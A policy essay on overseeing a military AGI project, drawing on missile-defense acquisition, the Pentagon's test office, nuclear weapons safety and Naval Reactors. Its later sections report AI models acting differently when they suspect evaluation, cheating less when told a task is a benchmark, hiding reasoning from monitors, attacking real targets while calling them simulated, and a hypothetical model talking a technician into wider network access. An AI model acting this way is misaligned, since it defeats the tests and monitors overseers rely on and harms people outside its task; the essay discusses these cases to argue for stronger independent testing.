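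Other large Air Force and Space Force programs now have similar managers, who say they do not intend the arrangement to be permanent, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Acquisition Czars Say They're Not Trying to Blow Up the System*. An AGI project would be an obvious candidate for such a manager. It might not need a special exemption, since it could use the software pathway and ask Michael's Barrier Removal Board to waive any remaining internal rules.

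### Which faults in an AGI could be repaired later

In some ways a model is much easier to repair than an interceptor, which crews have to lift out of a silo in Alaska and fix for $18 million. If an AI system on a military network gives bad advice about fuel supplies, engineers can retrain it and replace every copy within days. Early fielding may help, because users find mistakes that developers would not think to look for. Kadish's approach of fielding something limited and improving it is probably right for faults that people notice, as long as the model stays on its owners' systems.

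Fixing problems later would not work if somebody stole the model's weights. A project that moved its model to a poorly protected network to meet a deadline could improve the network afterward, but it could not recall the stolen copy. It also could not undo what a model had already done, such as giving an attacker access to a weapons network or persuading an official to start a fight.

Hidden misalignment is harder still. When a kill vehicle misses, the miss is obvious and the agency can investigate and try again, but a model that behaved well whenever it detected a test would seem to pass one test after another. The 2010 design flaw escaped every ground test and showed up only in flight. Similarly, an AGI's misalignment might show up only once commanders gave it real authority, and the project might not get a second attempt.

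The worst form of concurrency in an AGI project would be using a new model to help build its successor before the alignment team had finished testing it. If the new model wrote training code and graded its successor's answers, any fault could spread to the successor. The missile agency knew which ten interceptors it had to refit, but an AGI project might have to search millions of lines of code and every later model for the effects of a fault, perhaps with tools that the faulty model had helped to write. The project should therefore finish testing a model before using it to train another, even if it relaxes most other rules.

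The case for the partial shield also assumed that a faulty product would leave the country roughly where it had been, which is generally true of a failed interceptor. A misaligned AGI could leave the country considerably worse off, because it would act all the time, not only when an enemy launched something. An advocate of speed could answer that falling behind China would also leave the country worse off. That is a serious reply if China is close and its model would work, but it doesn't make the untested US model any safer.

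### Delay and scrutiny

The missile agency's exemption clearly saved some time at the beginning. The agency put interceptors in silos about two years after the President's order, which it could hardly have done under the ordinary process. It then lost much of that time to failed tests, redesigns and repairs. Four years of work on the redesigned kill vehicle, for example, produced nothing the country could use.

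The exemption removed less scrutiny than critics feared in 2002. Congress had ordered GAO to assess the agency every year, and GAO published 60 reports on missile defense between 2002 and October 2020. But for much of that time its auditors lacked good information. The agency did not report detailed baselines for each system until 2010, so Congress could not easily tell how late or expensive a system was. GAO also had no power to enforce its recommendations. The agency had agreed with most of the 61 it had made on missile defense since 2010, but GAO found in 2022 that 23 of the 61 still required action.

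Until 2020, the agency did not have to answer to an outside acquisition official who decided at each milestone whether a major program could continue. The deputy secretary's council could stop its work, but the council was set up to decide quickly and answered to the same Secretary who wanted the shield. For an AGI project, such an official's power to refuse would matter more than the rest of the acquisition process combined. The Secretary could reasonably excuse the project from writing long requirements and from waiting years between reviews. If he also let the project's own director approve each new phase, as the missile agency's director may now do for software, nobody outside the project would have to agree before a larger training run began.

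Even the auditors' role would be less secure in an AGI project. GAO learned much of what it knew about the interceptors from flights the agency announced and budgets Congress published. An AGI project would probably be highly classified, and its important failures would happen on a private network. GAO could still do the job if Congress required yearly reviews by law, as it did for missile defense, and made sure that some auditors had the clearances to see the work and the technical training to understand it.

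## The Pentagon's independent test office

GAO's auditors work mainly from a program's records, but the Pentagon also has an official who can insist on a realistic test. Since 1983 the law has required the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to check whether major weapons work when ordinary troops use them, and to report to Congress as well as the Secretary. An AGI project would need such an official. But Hegseth cut the director's office severely in 2025, and the newest AI models often infer that they are being tested.

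### Congress appoints a skeptic

Before 1983, the officials who oversaw weapons tests worked for the under secretary responsible for developing the weapons. Congress had reasons to distrust this arrangement. Soldiers had died in Vietnam because their M16 rifles jammed in combat, and the Army kept buying the Sergeant York antiaircraft gun while it was doing badly in tests. *After DOT&E* (Jones, 2025) traces the independent test office to the Military Reform Caucus, a bipartisan group in Congress that thought the services were avoiding rigorous tests.

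Pentagon leaders opposed the idea, arguing that they already had enough testers and that another office would slow programs down. The Senate voted for it anyway, by 91 to 5, according to Senator Warren's office (2026). The department then left the director's job empty until 1985. That summer, the defense secretary canceled the Sergeant York after tests that the new office oversaw. The Army had spent about $1.8 billion on it.

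The President must choose a civilian to direct the office, without regard to party, and the Senate must confirm the choice, according to the statute text in Counsel Stack's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*. A major program cannot begin its operational test until the director approves the test plan. The contractor's employees may take part in the test only if they would also work with the weapon in war. Before full production starts, the director must report on whether the test was adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. Nobody else in the department has to approve what the director tells the Secretary. The director also sends Congress an annual report, with an unclassified version if the original is classified, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 10, §139*.

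The office's director cannot stop a weapon from being fielded. The services run the tests, and the Secretary may field a weapon that failed them. The missile interceptors in Alaska stayed deployed despite the office's doubts about them. The office has influence because Congress reads its reports and controls the money.

### How to shoot at a Bradley

Testers and program managers often agree that a test is necessary but argue about its conditions. The best-known case involved the Bradley, an armored vehicle that carries infantry into battle. It had light aluminum armor, and the crew and passengers sat close to fuel, ammunition and antitank missiles. James Burton was an Air Force colonel who worked on testing in the Secretary's office, though not for the new director. He wanted to know what would happen to the people inside a Bradley when something hit it, so he proposed firing Soviet antitank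 weapons at Bradleys loaded with fuel and live ammunition, as they would be in combat.

The Army preferred to test individual components and pieces of armor, and to calculate the rest with computer models. It argued, reasonably, that a loaded Bradley cost more than a million dollars and might burn up on the first shot, leaving engineers little to study, whereas smaller tests could isolate the cause of each kind of damage. But the models could only include effects that somebody had thought of and measured. Burton suspected that many of the casualties would come from fire, toxic gas and exploding ammunition, which were hard to calculate.

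According to Burton, the Army arranged some of the early shots so the vehicle would survive, for example by filling fuel tanks with water and using a weaker foreign-made rocket. His superiors tried to transfer him to Alaska, and he kept his job only because members of Congress intervened. Later tests used loaded vehicles. The Army moved some of the ammunition, added liners to catch flying metal, and eventually fitted more armor. Burton retired in 1986 rather than accept another transfer.

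Congress legally required live-fire testing that year, after Army officials had allegedly misled lawmakers about the Bradley's performance, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). The law requires the services to fire realistic munitions at a vehicle carrying all the flammable and explosive material it would normally carry in combat. The director now oversees these tests too. Congress had learned that a manager who chooses the test conditions can get a passing grade without falsifying any results. Managers of an AGI project could do much the same by testing a model only on tasks that gave it no incentive to misbehave.

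### Thirty positions

On May 27, 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians, only one of them a senior executive, and 15 military staff. His order, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), also ended contractor support within seven days and put the office's senior executives on leave. He wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons, and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year. He gave a broader reason in a November speech, quoted in Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026): "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Operational risk includes the risk that soldiers die because a weapon arrives late.

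People have described the size of the cut differently because they counted different things. The office had 126 authorized civilian positions, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) gave the earlier staff as 94, including 82 civilians, which made the cut a little more than half. By January 2026 the number of authorized civilian positions had risen to 45. The cyber unit had nine of its ten positions back, but the land warfare unit had only five of 19, according to the staffing table in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The office also abolished the unit that had handled emerging technologies.

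Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, called the order "reckless and damaging". GAO reported in June 2026 that the changes had streamlined some processes but left the remaining staff with more programs than they could handle, some in fields they did not know. The number of programs the office oversaw fell from 265 to 173 in a year. Some were removed because they had finished testing or ended, but other removals were harder to explain. POGO's *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops* points out that the office stopped overseeing operational tests of the Army's new rifle, although the failures of an earlier rifle had helped lead to the office's creation.

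GAO did not identify any weapon that had reached troops with a hidden fault because of the cuts. Such a fault might take years to appear, and having fewer testers makes it less likely that anyone will record it. The office has 45 civilian positions to oversee annual hardware spending that the Stimson Center's *Are We in a Pentagon Wars 2.0?* puts at $315 billion.

Three of GAO's other findings would matter to an AGI project. The office lost some of its secure rooms, which made it harder to oversee classified programs. It also lost senior deputies whose standing was similar to a two-star general's, so testers now have less standing when they object. Finally, it oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 programs on the department's pathway for rapid prototyping and fielding. Staff told GAO that the services might use this pathway to avoid operational and live-fire tests. The law does not explicitly require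 the office to oversee rapid or classified programs, and an AGI project would probably be both. The director or the Secretary could still add it to the oversight list, according to POGO's *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*.

Congress tried to repair some of the damage through section 904 of the 2026 defense act, which directs the Secretary to request enough money for the director to do the job. But the office missed a deadline to report to Congress on how the reorganization had affected testing, and had still not sent the report in May 2026.

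That summer the office also removed 25 years of unclassified annual reports from the public internet on the orders of its director, Amy Henninger, according to Babel's *Pentagon closes access to weapons test reports*, which relays a Bloomberg story. A defense official said adversaries could use AI to combine the reports into a detailed picture of American weaknesses. The concern is plausible and resembles Amodei's fear about what AI could do with scattered data on private citizens, but foreign intelligence services have had 25 years to copy the old reports. In August, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross asked Hegseth to put the reports back online and reverse the cuts. At the end of that month, readers still needed a department identity card to see the reports.

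Congress wrote the director's independence into law, but the Secretary could still take away most of the staff. An alignment tester with the same protections would have the same weakness unless Congress also set a minimum staff size and gave the staff their own budget line.

### The department's rules for testing AI

The Pentagon has no single rulebook for testing AI, and most of its existing rules deal with particular uses.

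| Rule | What it covers | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action | In force; the House committee's 2027 bill would require an update |
| The AI office's test guidance | AI-enabled systems in general | Advice to program managers |
| Section 1533 of the 2026 defense act | AI models the department uses or is considering | Law; framework due June 2027, assessments of major systems due January 2028 |
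| AI incident and vulnerability reporting | Failures and weaknesses in the department's AI | Proposed for 2027; not law |

The department first issued its directive on autonomous weapons in 2012 and rewrote it in 2023. The directive does not ban such weapons, but it requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Testers must show that a weapon behaves as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and must test it again if it changes through further learning. Senior officials review most of these weapons before development and again before fielding, though the deputy secretary can waive the review when the military need is urgent. According to Lawfare, Section 1061 of the 2026 act gives Congress more oversight of autonomous weapons, including access to the department's legal analysis.

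The requirement to retest a system after it learns would be useful for an AGI. But the directive exempts cyber tools and covers other software only if it is part of a weapon. A model could therefore write the project's code, advise a commander or break into an enemy network without being subject to the directive.

The AI office's guidance is broader and divides testing into four parts: the model alone, the model inside a larger system, the people who use it, and all of these together in realistic operations. Tidewatch, for example, might recognize ships perfectly in the laboratory but fail when an old radar sends it data in an unexpected format. Or the software might work while the watch officer misreads the screen. The test office issued its own manual for AI-enabled and autonomous systems in December 2024, less than six months before Hegseth cut the staff who would have applied it.

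Section 1533, which exempts systems still in research, has other limits. The full text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025) requires standards for performance, documentation, testing, ethics and security, with the level of scrutiny depending on how risky the use is. The team may rely on other agencies' assessments instead of repeating every test. But Congress also told the team to help with "rapid development or procurement", and put it under the head of the AI office, whose main job is to spread the tools the team would assess. The required members include acquisition officials, information officers and representatives of the combatant commands, but not the director of operational testing. The Secretary may add others. The team expires at the end of 2030.

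Congress did not mention deception or hidden goals in the section, but Apollo Research's *AI Security in the NDAA* (2025) discusses it in connection with misalignment, which the organization thinks could lead to a loss of control in military settings. The law leaves the test procedures to the team, so the team could test for deception and hidden goals. ARI, an advocacy group that welcomed the provision, argues in *Five AI policy wins in the NDAA* that oversight of military AI can't be ad hoc. A common framework would at least let people in different offices compare their results.

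The House Armed Services Committee's draft bill for 2027 includes a program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. The program could help a good deal, because a strange failure in one command may look isolated until someone sees others like it. The draft also contains a separate "rapid deployment framework" for AI models. Congress has not finished the bill, so neither provision is law.

### Faults that no requirement mentions

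Alignment testing could borrow the test office's independence and its insistence on realistic trials. A tester who does not work for the project's director has less reason to overlook a bad result. An alignment test should also resemble the job the model will do, with real tools and long tasks, for the same reason that Burton wanted fuel in the tanks. A model's answers to questions about honesty are very little evidence of what it would do with access to a military network and a difficult deadline.

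Comparison with a written requirement is much less useful. It works when the buyer knows what failure looks like. The Army might not have known how a Bradley would burn, but everyone agreed that burning was bad and could see when it happened. Suppose instead that Tidewatch scored better in training whenever it had more data, and learned to seek access to as many feeds as possible. In the fleet, it persuades a helpful technician to connect it to systems it doesn't need. It still passes, because it meets every figure in the Navy's requirement and nobody thought to specify how much access it should seek.

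The drafters could add that line once they knew about the problem, but the next version might develop a different one. An alignment team therefore needs permission to look for faults that the requirement doesn't mention and to report them as failures. The best legal precedent may be the director's existing duty to judge whether a weapon is "suitable" for combat, not merely whether it meets its specification.

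### When the model suspects a test

An AI model may behave differently if it infers that it is being tested, unlike a Bradley, which burns the same way whether or not the shot is a test. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models before their release, published evidence of this problem on December 2, 2026. Since May it had been using these tests to track how easily a monitor could catch a model misbehaving. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

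In 96 percent of runs of one test, a prerelease version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. OpenAI found in its own tests that its agents wrote down noticeably less of their reasoning when told that a monitor was watching.

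An earlier study, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), illustrates how the institute tests alignment. The researchers had four models work as coding assistants in a simulated AI laboratory, watched for attempts to sabotage safety research, and found no confirmed cases. This is reassuring only if the models would have done the same in a real laboratory, and a model that suspects it is in a simulation might behave differently.

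It is easy to read too much into the 96 percent figure, because a model can consider that it is in a test without believing it, and a model that does believe it may still behave as usual. It would also help to know how often the model has the same thought during ordinary work. If it wonders about tests almost all the time, its behavior in a test may be quite representative of its usual behavior. AISI has studied this comparison by building scenarios that models suspected less often and checking whether models could tell them from records of the staff's real use of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool (AISI describes the method).

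Some evidence suggests that models behave differently when they suspect a test. Anthropic's internal review of Mythos 5.2 linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model in 43 percent of audit transcripts, up from 36 percent or less for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticizes the company for giving little or no estimate of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Another researcher ran a small experiment on Claude Fable 5.2, a related model, using a task that tempted it to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent after the researcher added a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behavior. The previous version's rate barely changed, from 57 to 53 percent. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice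 (2026) calls this work very tentative because it took only a couple of days, but the drop is too large to dismiss easily.

Models can also make the opposite mistake and treat real events as a test. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity evaluations, an earlier model called Mythos 5 tried to attack the software supply chain of real people unconnected to the evaluation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the episode in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. This should particularly worry a military owner, because armed forces spend much of their time in exercises that imitate war as closely as possible, and a model trained on those exercises might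 mistake a real crisis for another exercise.

The researchers recommend counting bad behavior in a test as important evidence of misalignment even if the model thought the situation was simulated. Good behavior deserves less weight, because the model could be well trained or could be acting carefully because it suspects it is being watched. A test director could therefore report with some confidence that a model had failed, but could not certify it as safe the way the office certifies a truck as suitable for combat. Commanders waiting for the model would find this frustrating and might reasonably ask what result would satisfy the testers.

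There is no single solution yet, but some methods would make a pass more convincing. Testers could hide trials inside real work, using real data and networks, which the Pentagon could arrange more easily than most organizations. They could also examine the model's internal activity for signs that it had recognized a test, as Anthropic did. A model's owner can do this at will because it has the weights, but a customer often can't. OpenAI also monitors its models in training and internal use and uses auditing agents to look for misbehavior, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). But the UK findings suggest that monitoring is getting harder too.

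### Companies without a statutory tester

A defender of Pentagon ownership can fairly reply that private laboratories face the same difficulty. A model that detects a military test will also detect a company's test. Companies also have no Senate-confirmed director of testing who can report bad news to Congress. Their testers ultimately answer to a chief executive who wants to release the product.

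This is the best argument for the Pentagon on testing, but it describes the office Congress designed better than the one that exists now. A staff of 45 civilians, trained mostly to judge ships, aircraft and missiles, would need a great deal of help to examine a frontier model. The leading companies and institutes such as AISI have most of the relevant skill. The companies have also been more open in at least one respect. Anthropic published figures that allowed an outsider to criticize its handling of test awareness, while the Pentagon's test office was taking its reports offline.

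Congress could combine the two arrangements by giving the director enough specialists, secure rooms and computing power to examine the project's models, and by letting outside researchers with clearances repeat the work. It would also have to change when the director's report is due. For a weapon, the report is due by full production, since the services can build a few for testing before they buy hundreds. A model has no production line, so the director would need to approve a test plan before training began and report before the project used the finished model for anything other than testing, including work on its successor.

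## Safety of nuclear weapons and submarine reactors in military hands

The Pentagon's test director can report that a weapon is unsafe but cannot keep it out of service. Engineers had much the same problem in the early 1970s, when they concluded that some American nuclear bombs might go off in a fire or a crash. One of the weapons that worried them stayed on bombers ready for takeoff until 1990. The armed forces have done far better with the reactors that drive submarines and aircraft carriers. The Navy says it has run them since 1955 without a reactor accident, under an official who can stop a ship from using its reactor.

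### Always and never

Designers must ensure that a nuclear weapon always works when the President orders its use and never causes a nuclear explosion otherwise. These demands conflict because every switch added to guard against an accident is also a part that could fail in a war.

Crews of the first atomic bombs largely avoided the conflict between safety and readiness by keeping the nuclear core apart from the explosives until shortly before use. In the late 1950s the military began receiving "sealed-pit" weapons, which held their nuclear material permanently and were ready for immediate use. Documents in the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) show that in 1958 the Joint Chiefs of Staff called the risk of an accidental nuclear explosion a "negligible factor", partly because a weapon needed four separate controls to go off. An officer told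 President Eisenhower that the probability "approaches zero".

Specialists were less confident. Sandia, a laboratory in New Mexico, designs the electrical systems that arm and fire the weapons. A physicist there, apparently Carl Carlson, wrote in 1959 that the need to keep weapons ready for war made safety a matter of "playing percentages". He also worried that others might mistake an accident for the start of a nuclear war. General Thomas Power, who commanded the bombers, thought an accidental detonation extremely unlikely. He wanted a "point of balance" that weighed safety against reliability and quick reaction.

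### Two bombs over Goldsboro

In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up in the air near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two Mark 39 hydrogen bombs. The crew had left both on "safe". But each bomb had safety pins that the crew could pull out with cords before an attack, and the aircraft's movement as it came apart pulled them out. Both bombs began the steps that lead to an explosion.

The first bomb came down by parachute and landed almost intact. It had gone through most of the arming sequence but did not explode because one switch was still on "safe". The second bomb's parachute did not open, and it fell too fast for its timer to start the high-voltage battery. The impact turned its switch to "armed" but also broke the contacts inside, which had to be intact for the bomb to go off.

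Parker Jones, who supervised nuclear weapons safety at Sandia, wrote in 1969 that only a "simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" on the first bomb had prevented a catastrophe. Montana Public Radio (2013) quoted the document after its release. The investigators could fairly say that the switch had worked, but the same kind of switch had failed in other incidents.

The accident exposed a mistake in the Joint Chiefs' reasoning. Four controls give excellent protection if they fail independently, because all four would have to fail by coincidence. But a single crash could defeat several at once. An AGI project that relied on four monitoring systems could make the same mistake if the model could get past all of them with a single deception.

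Commanders do not always have to give up readiness to get safety. General Power had wanted to remove the cords two years earlier because he found them inconvenient. The military had already begun removing them when the B-52 crashed, and the investigators urged it to hurry.

### Making a bomb fail safely

B-52 accidents at Palomares in Spain in 1966 and near Thule in Greenland in 1968 caused no nuclear explosion, but they scattered plutonium and required expensive cleanups. In 1968 the Pentagon limited the chance of a premature nuclear explosion to one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions and one in a million in an accident.

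Sandia's engineers could not show that the older bombs met the second limit. Fire makes electrical equipment behave in ways its designers never intended. A circuit board that normally blocks current can conduct it once charred, and melted solder can run from one connection into another. The engineers could show that a burned bomb was unpredictable but could not calculate how likely it was to explode.

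*Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), a House Armed Services Committee report by a panel of three physicists under Sidney Drell, explains a safety design developed in 1972. The parts that fire the weapon sit inside a barrier that keeps out stray electricity. Current can enter only through two switches called strong links. One closes when it receives a specific code from the crew, and the other closes when it senses the motion of a weapon on its proper flight path. Tests suggested that a single strong link would fail to keep current out in fewer than one accident in a thousand. If the two fail independently, the chance that both fail in an accident is less than 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million.

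Besides relying on independence, the engineers put a weak link inside the barrier. A weak link is a part the weapon needs to explode, such as a capacitor, that heat ruins before the strong-link switches fail. A fire hot enough to defeat those switches will therefore already have disabled the bomb. The engineers could establish which parts fail first by burning many of them, without having to predict every possible fire.

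A related invention, "insensitive" explosive, made it less likely that an accident would scatter plutonium. The conventional explosive around a bomb's core can detonate if it hits something at about 100 miles an hour, while the insensitive type needs an impact of at least 1,200. But insensitive explosive has only about two-thirds as much energy per pound, so it makes a warhead heavier.

### Nearly 16 years of warnings

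Bob Peurifoy became Sandia's director of weapon development in September 1973. By the end of the year he had concluded that the bombs carried by aircraft were a serious risk and that the new safety system should be added to the older models. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens 2001) gives the fullest account of what followed. Stevens managed Sandia's nuclear safety department and was Peurifoy's ally, so he is not neutral, but he is also hard on his own laboratory.

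The first opposition came from Sandia's civilian managers. At a briefing in February 1974, two vice presidents argued that refitting the bombs would imply that Sandia had made mistakes. They also said new weapons would eventually replace the old ones, and that the work would take money from more interesting research. The general in charge of military applications at the civilian atomic agency heard the proposal that April but took no action.

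In November, Peurifoy's superior, Glenn Fowler, put the warning in a formal letter. He recommended that the government refit or retire seven types of weapon and replace four others over the next ten years. In the meantime, he wanted officials to tell the secretary of defense about the danger and to limit the use of these weapons on alert, when loaded bombers wait near a runway for orders to take off.

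Sandia could do little more than recommend changes. Congress had put civilians in charge of the bomb program in 1946, but by the 1960s the armed forces held most of the finished weapons. Don Cotter, the Pentagon's senior official for atomic weapons and a former Sandia employee, visited the laboratory to see parts that had been through fires and, by Stevens's account, was furious. Officials mostly responded by ordering more studies. Sandia's staff kept showing the burned parts to visitors, and by 1990 about 5,000 people had seen the briefing.

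| Weapons | Warning | Response | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older bombs in general | Sandia had a remedy by 1973 | The government began modifying them in 1984 | 11 years |
| B28 and B53 bombs, Genie and Nike Hercules missiles | Sandia called for urgent action after studies in the mid-1970s | The Pentagon agreed in principle in 1979, but all four were still a concern in 1986 | About a decade, without a full solution |
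| SRAM-A missile with the W69 warhead | Warnings began in 1974 | The Pentagon took it off alert in June 1990 | Nearly 16 years |

Officials delayed refitting bombs because the work takes them out of service for a while, and because they expected better weapons to arrive soon. They also pointed out that no American nuclear weapon had ever exploded by accident. Ray Kidder made the same point in his 1991 *Assessment of the Safety of US Nuclear Weapons*, calling the arsenal's nuclear safety record perfect over 45 years.

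That record was weaker evidence of safety than it sounded. American nuclear weapons were in at least 31 serious accidents from 1950 to 1968. If each accident had carried a 5 percent chance of a nuclear explosion, 50,000 times the limit the Pentagon set in 1968, there would still have been about a one in five chance that none of the 31 caused one. Some of the weapons had no core in place, so the record is even weaker evidence that the sealed-pit designs were safe.

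The SRAM-A was a short-range missile that B-52s carried on alert. In September 1980 a B-52 loaded with nuclear weapons caught fire at Grand Forks, North Dakota, and the wind happened to blow the flames away from the weapons. Even so, the missile remained on alert through the 1980s. Peurifoy wrote to the acting head of the Energy Department's weapons program in February 1988 and got no reply. A year later Sandia's president wrote to the same official, rather than to someone more senior, because he wanted to stay on good terms with him, but he got no reply either.

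In April 1989 Senator John Glenn, who was in New Mexico to campaign for a colleague, spent half a day at Sandia and happened to hear Peurifoy's briefing. Glenn raised the issue with the new secretary of energy. The Energy and Defense Departments then set up a joint safety committee, but Defense would have outvoted Energy five to one, and Energy had no veto.

The committee's co-chairman from the Pentagon insisted that a study of the missile estimate the probability of an accident. The Energy Department had long argued that burned hardware was too unpredictable for such estimates, so the demand could easily have kept the missile on alert indefinitely. On June 8, 1990, after the *Washington Post* published the story, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney took the missile off alert. The study confirmed in July that the missile was not safe enough. Gordon Moe, a consultant who had pressed the case in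 Washington, left his firm, apparently because he had annoyed its military customers.

Alignment researchers should expect the same demand for a number, and they would be less able to meet it. Sandia's engineers could show that a charred circuit board carried current, and they had a cheap, proven remedy. A warning about a model's hidden goals, without such a demonstration or an agreed remedy, might have fared no better with Cotter.

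### What the Drell panel found

The Drell panel reported in December 1990. At the start of that year, only 52 percent of the weapons in the stockpile had the modern electrical safety system, and 25 percent had insensitive explosive. Calculations on faster computers had also shown that some warheads were more likely to cause an accidental nuclear explosion than anyone had believed.

The panel wrote that work on older weapons had gone slowly because the improvement program, within its budget, gave priority to producing new ones. It also criticized the government's safety reviews. The service that used a weapon always chaired the group that checked whether it met the standards, and most members usually reported to that service. The new joint committee had a similar weakness. Its chairman had to be an active-duty officer, and the man in the job was a one-star admiral with two-star officers among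 his members. The panel called this a "career threatening" conflict of interest.

Drell and his colleagues wanted to reverse the burden of proof, so that the military could deploy a weapon only after someone had shown it was safe. They proposed "Red Teams" to look for dangers that the designers had missed. These teams would exclude anyone on the weapon's development team and could take disputes directly to the secretaries of defense and energy.

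The panel was more cautious about the W88, the newest warhead for the Navy's Trident II missile. In 1983 the government had chosen conventional explosive for it because insensitive explosive, the safer kind, was heavier. Using the safer kind would have meant smaller explosions, seven warheads per missile instead of eight, or the loss of perhaps a tenth of the missile's range. The panel did not say that the choice was wrong, but it asked for a review because the Cold War was ending. The W88 is still in service with conventional explosive. A military owner may understand a safer design and still decide that the lost performance matters more.

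The panel also praised the armed forces' professionalism. It noted that they had quickly fixed a serious problem with nuclear artillery shells, and that no accident had scattered plutonium since bombers stopped flying with nuclear weapons on routine alert in 1968. According to the Los Alamos Study Group's *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, a follow-up from the mid-1990s, the government resolved most of the panel's concerns largely by retiring older weapons, which was easier once the Soviet threat had gone. Nuclear Watch New Mexico (2019), in a tribute to Peurifoy, asks whether officials would respond any faster to a major new problem today.

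### Rickover's organization

Hyman Rickover, a Navy engineer, began work on submarine reactors in the late 1940s and ran the program until 1982. He held positions in both the Navy and the civilian Atomic Energy Commission, so he could request something as a naval officer and approve it as a commission official. The office he built, now called Naval Reactors, still belongs to both the Navy and the Energy Department.

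According to the Department of Energy's *Powering the Navy*, a small headquarters controls the program, which has "cradle-to-grave responsibility" for naval nuclear propulsion. The same organization designs the reactors, oversees their construction and maintenance, trains the crews, and disposes of the fuel. Rickover personally interviewed the officers who wanted to join, and his successors have continued the practice. Examiners regularly drill each crew, and a crew that does badly can lose permission to run its reactor until it retrains and passes.

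President Reagan wrote the director's position into an executive order when Rickover retired. The order, published by the Reagan Library (1982), sets a term of eight years. The secretaries of the Navy and energy need the President's approval to appoint a director, and they can shorten or extend the term only if both agree. An officer who takes the job is nominated for four-star admiral, the Navy's highest peacetime rank. *50 USC 2406* also gives the director direct access to the secretary of energy.

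Since 1984, Congress has prevented later presidents from changing the arrangement on their own. Under the U.S. Code's *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program* (2025), Reagan's order remains in force "until changed by law".

### The reactors' record

All of the Navy's submarines and aircraft carriers, roughly 80 ships, run on nuclear power. By the count of the Navy's nuclear propulsion program, its ships had traveled more than 170 million miles on nuclear power by the mid-2020s, and its reactors had run for more than 7,000 years in total. The program reports no reactor accident and no release of radioactivity that harmed people or the environment.

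The Navy has lost two nuclear submarines, the *Thresher* in 1963 and the *Scorpion* in 1968, but it does not blame a reactor accident for either. The *Thresher* is still an awkward case for Rickover's admirers because his staff's caution made the reactor slow to restart. Investigators thought a pipe had probably burst during a deep dive and that the water had damaged electrical equipment. The reactor shut down as designed, which left the submarine without the power it needed to surface, and the restart procedure was slow because it was meant to protect the reactor. All 129 people aboard died, and the program later adopted a faster restart. A reactor, like a bomb, has to be available when its crew needs it, and Rickover's staff had been too cautious.

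Critics also object to the program's cost and secrecy. It costs the Energy Department alone about $2 billion a year, and the Navy retired its nuclear-powered cruisers in the 1990s largely because they cost too much to run. The commission that licenses civilian reactors does not license the Navy's, and much of the technical information is classified, so outsiders mostly have to rely on the program's own account of its record.

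Rickover also resisted new designs. He tried a reactor cooled by liquid sodium in the submarine *Seawolf* in the 1950s, had trouble with leaks, and replaced it with one cooled by pressurized water, which the Navy has used ever since. His critics are probably right that this kept out lighter and more powerful reactors, but decades with one type of reactor probably also gave the staff an unusually thorough knowledge of how it fails, as his defenders can argue.

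Some sailors were also dishonest despite strict training. In 2007 the Navy found that sailors on the submarine *Hampton* had skipped required checks of the reactor's water and falsified the records. In 2014 it dismissed at least 34 sailors for cheating on tests at a reactor training site in South Carolina. Nobody was hurt in either case, and the Navy caught the offenders, but the cheating at the training site had gone on for years.

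### Why the records differ

Civilian involvement alone does not explain the difference in safety, because nuclear weapons also had two departments responsible for them. In the mid-1970s the government studied whether to move the bomb program into the Pentagon, and Stevens writes that the strongest argument against it was the value of two independent judgments about safety. Keeping two departments was probably wise, but it did not get the old bombs repaired.

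The departments divided their powers differently in the bomb and naval reactor programs. Sandia's engineers could judge whether a bomb was safe, but the armed forces decided whether it stayed on alert. The head of Naval Reactors has both the technical knowledge and the power to act on it. The bomb program provides limited evidence that this difference matters. Peurifoy could insist on the new safety system in weapons that Sandia was still designing, and the first bomb with it entered service in 1977. He could only ask for changes to weapons the military already had, and that work began seven years later.

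The director of Naval Reactors is usually an admiral, so the safety staff answer to a member of the service that uses the reactors. But he already holds the Navy's highest peacetime rank, expects to serve for eight years, and can't be dismissed by any single secretary. The one-star admiral on the weapons committee had none of these protections. The Navy also has a strong interest in reactor safety, because crews live close to the reactors and foreign governments could close their ports to its ships after a serious accident.

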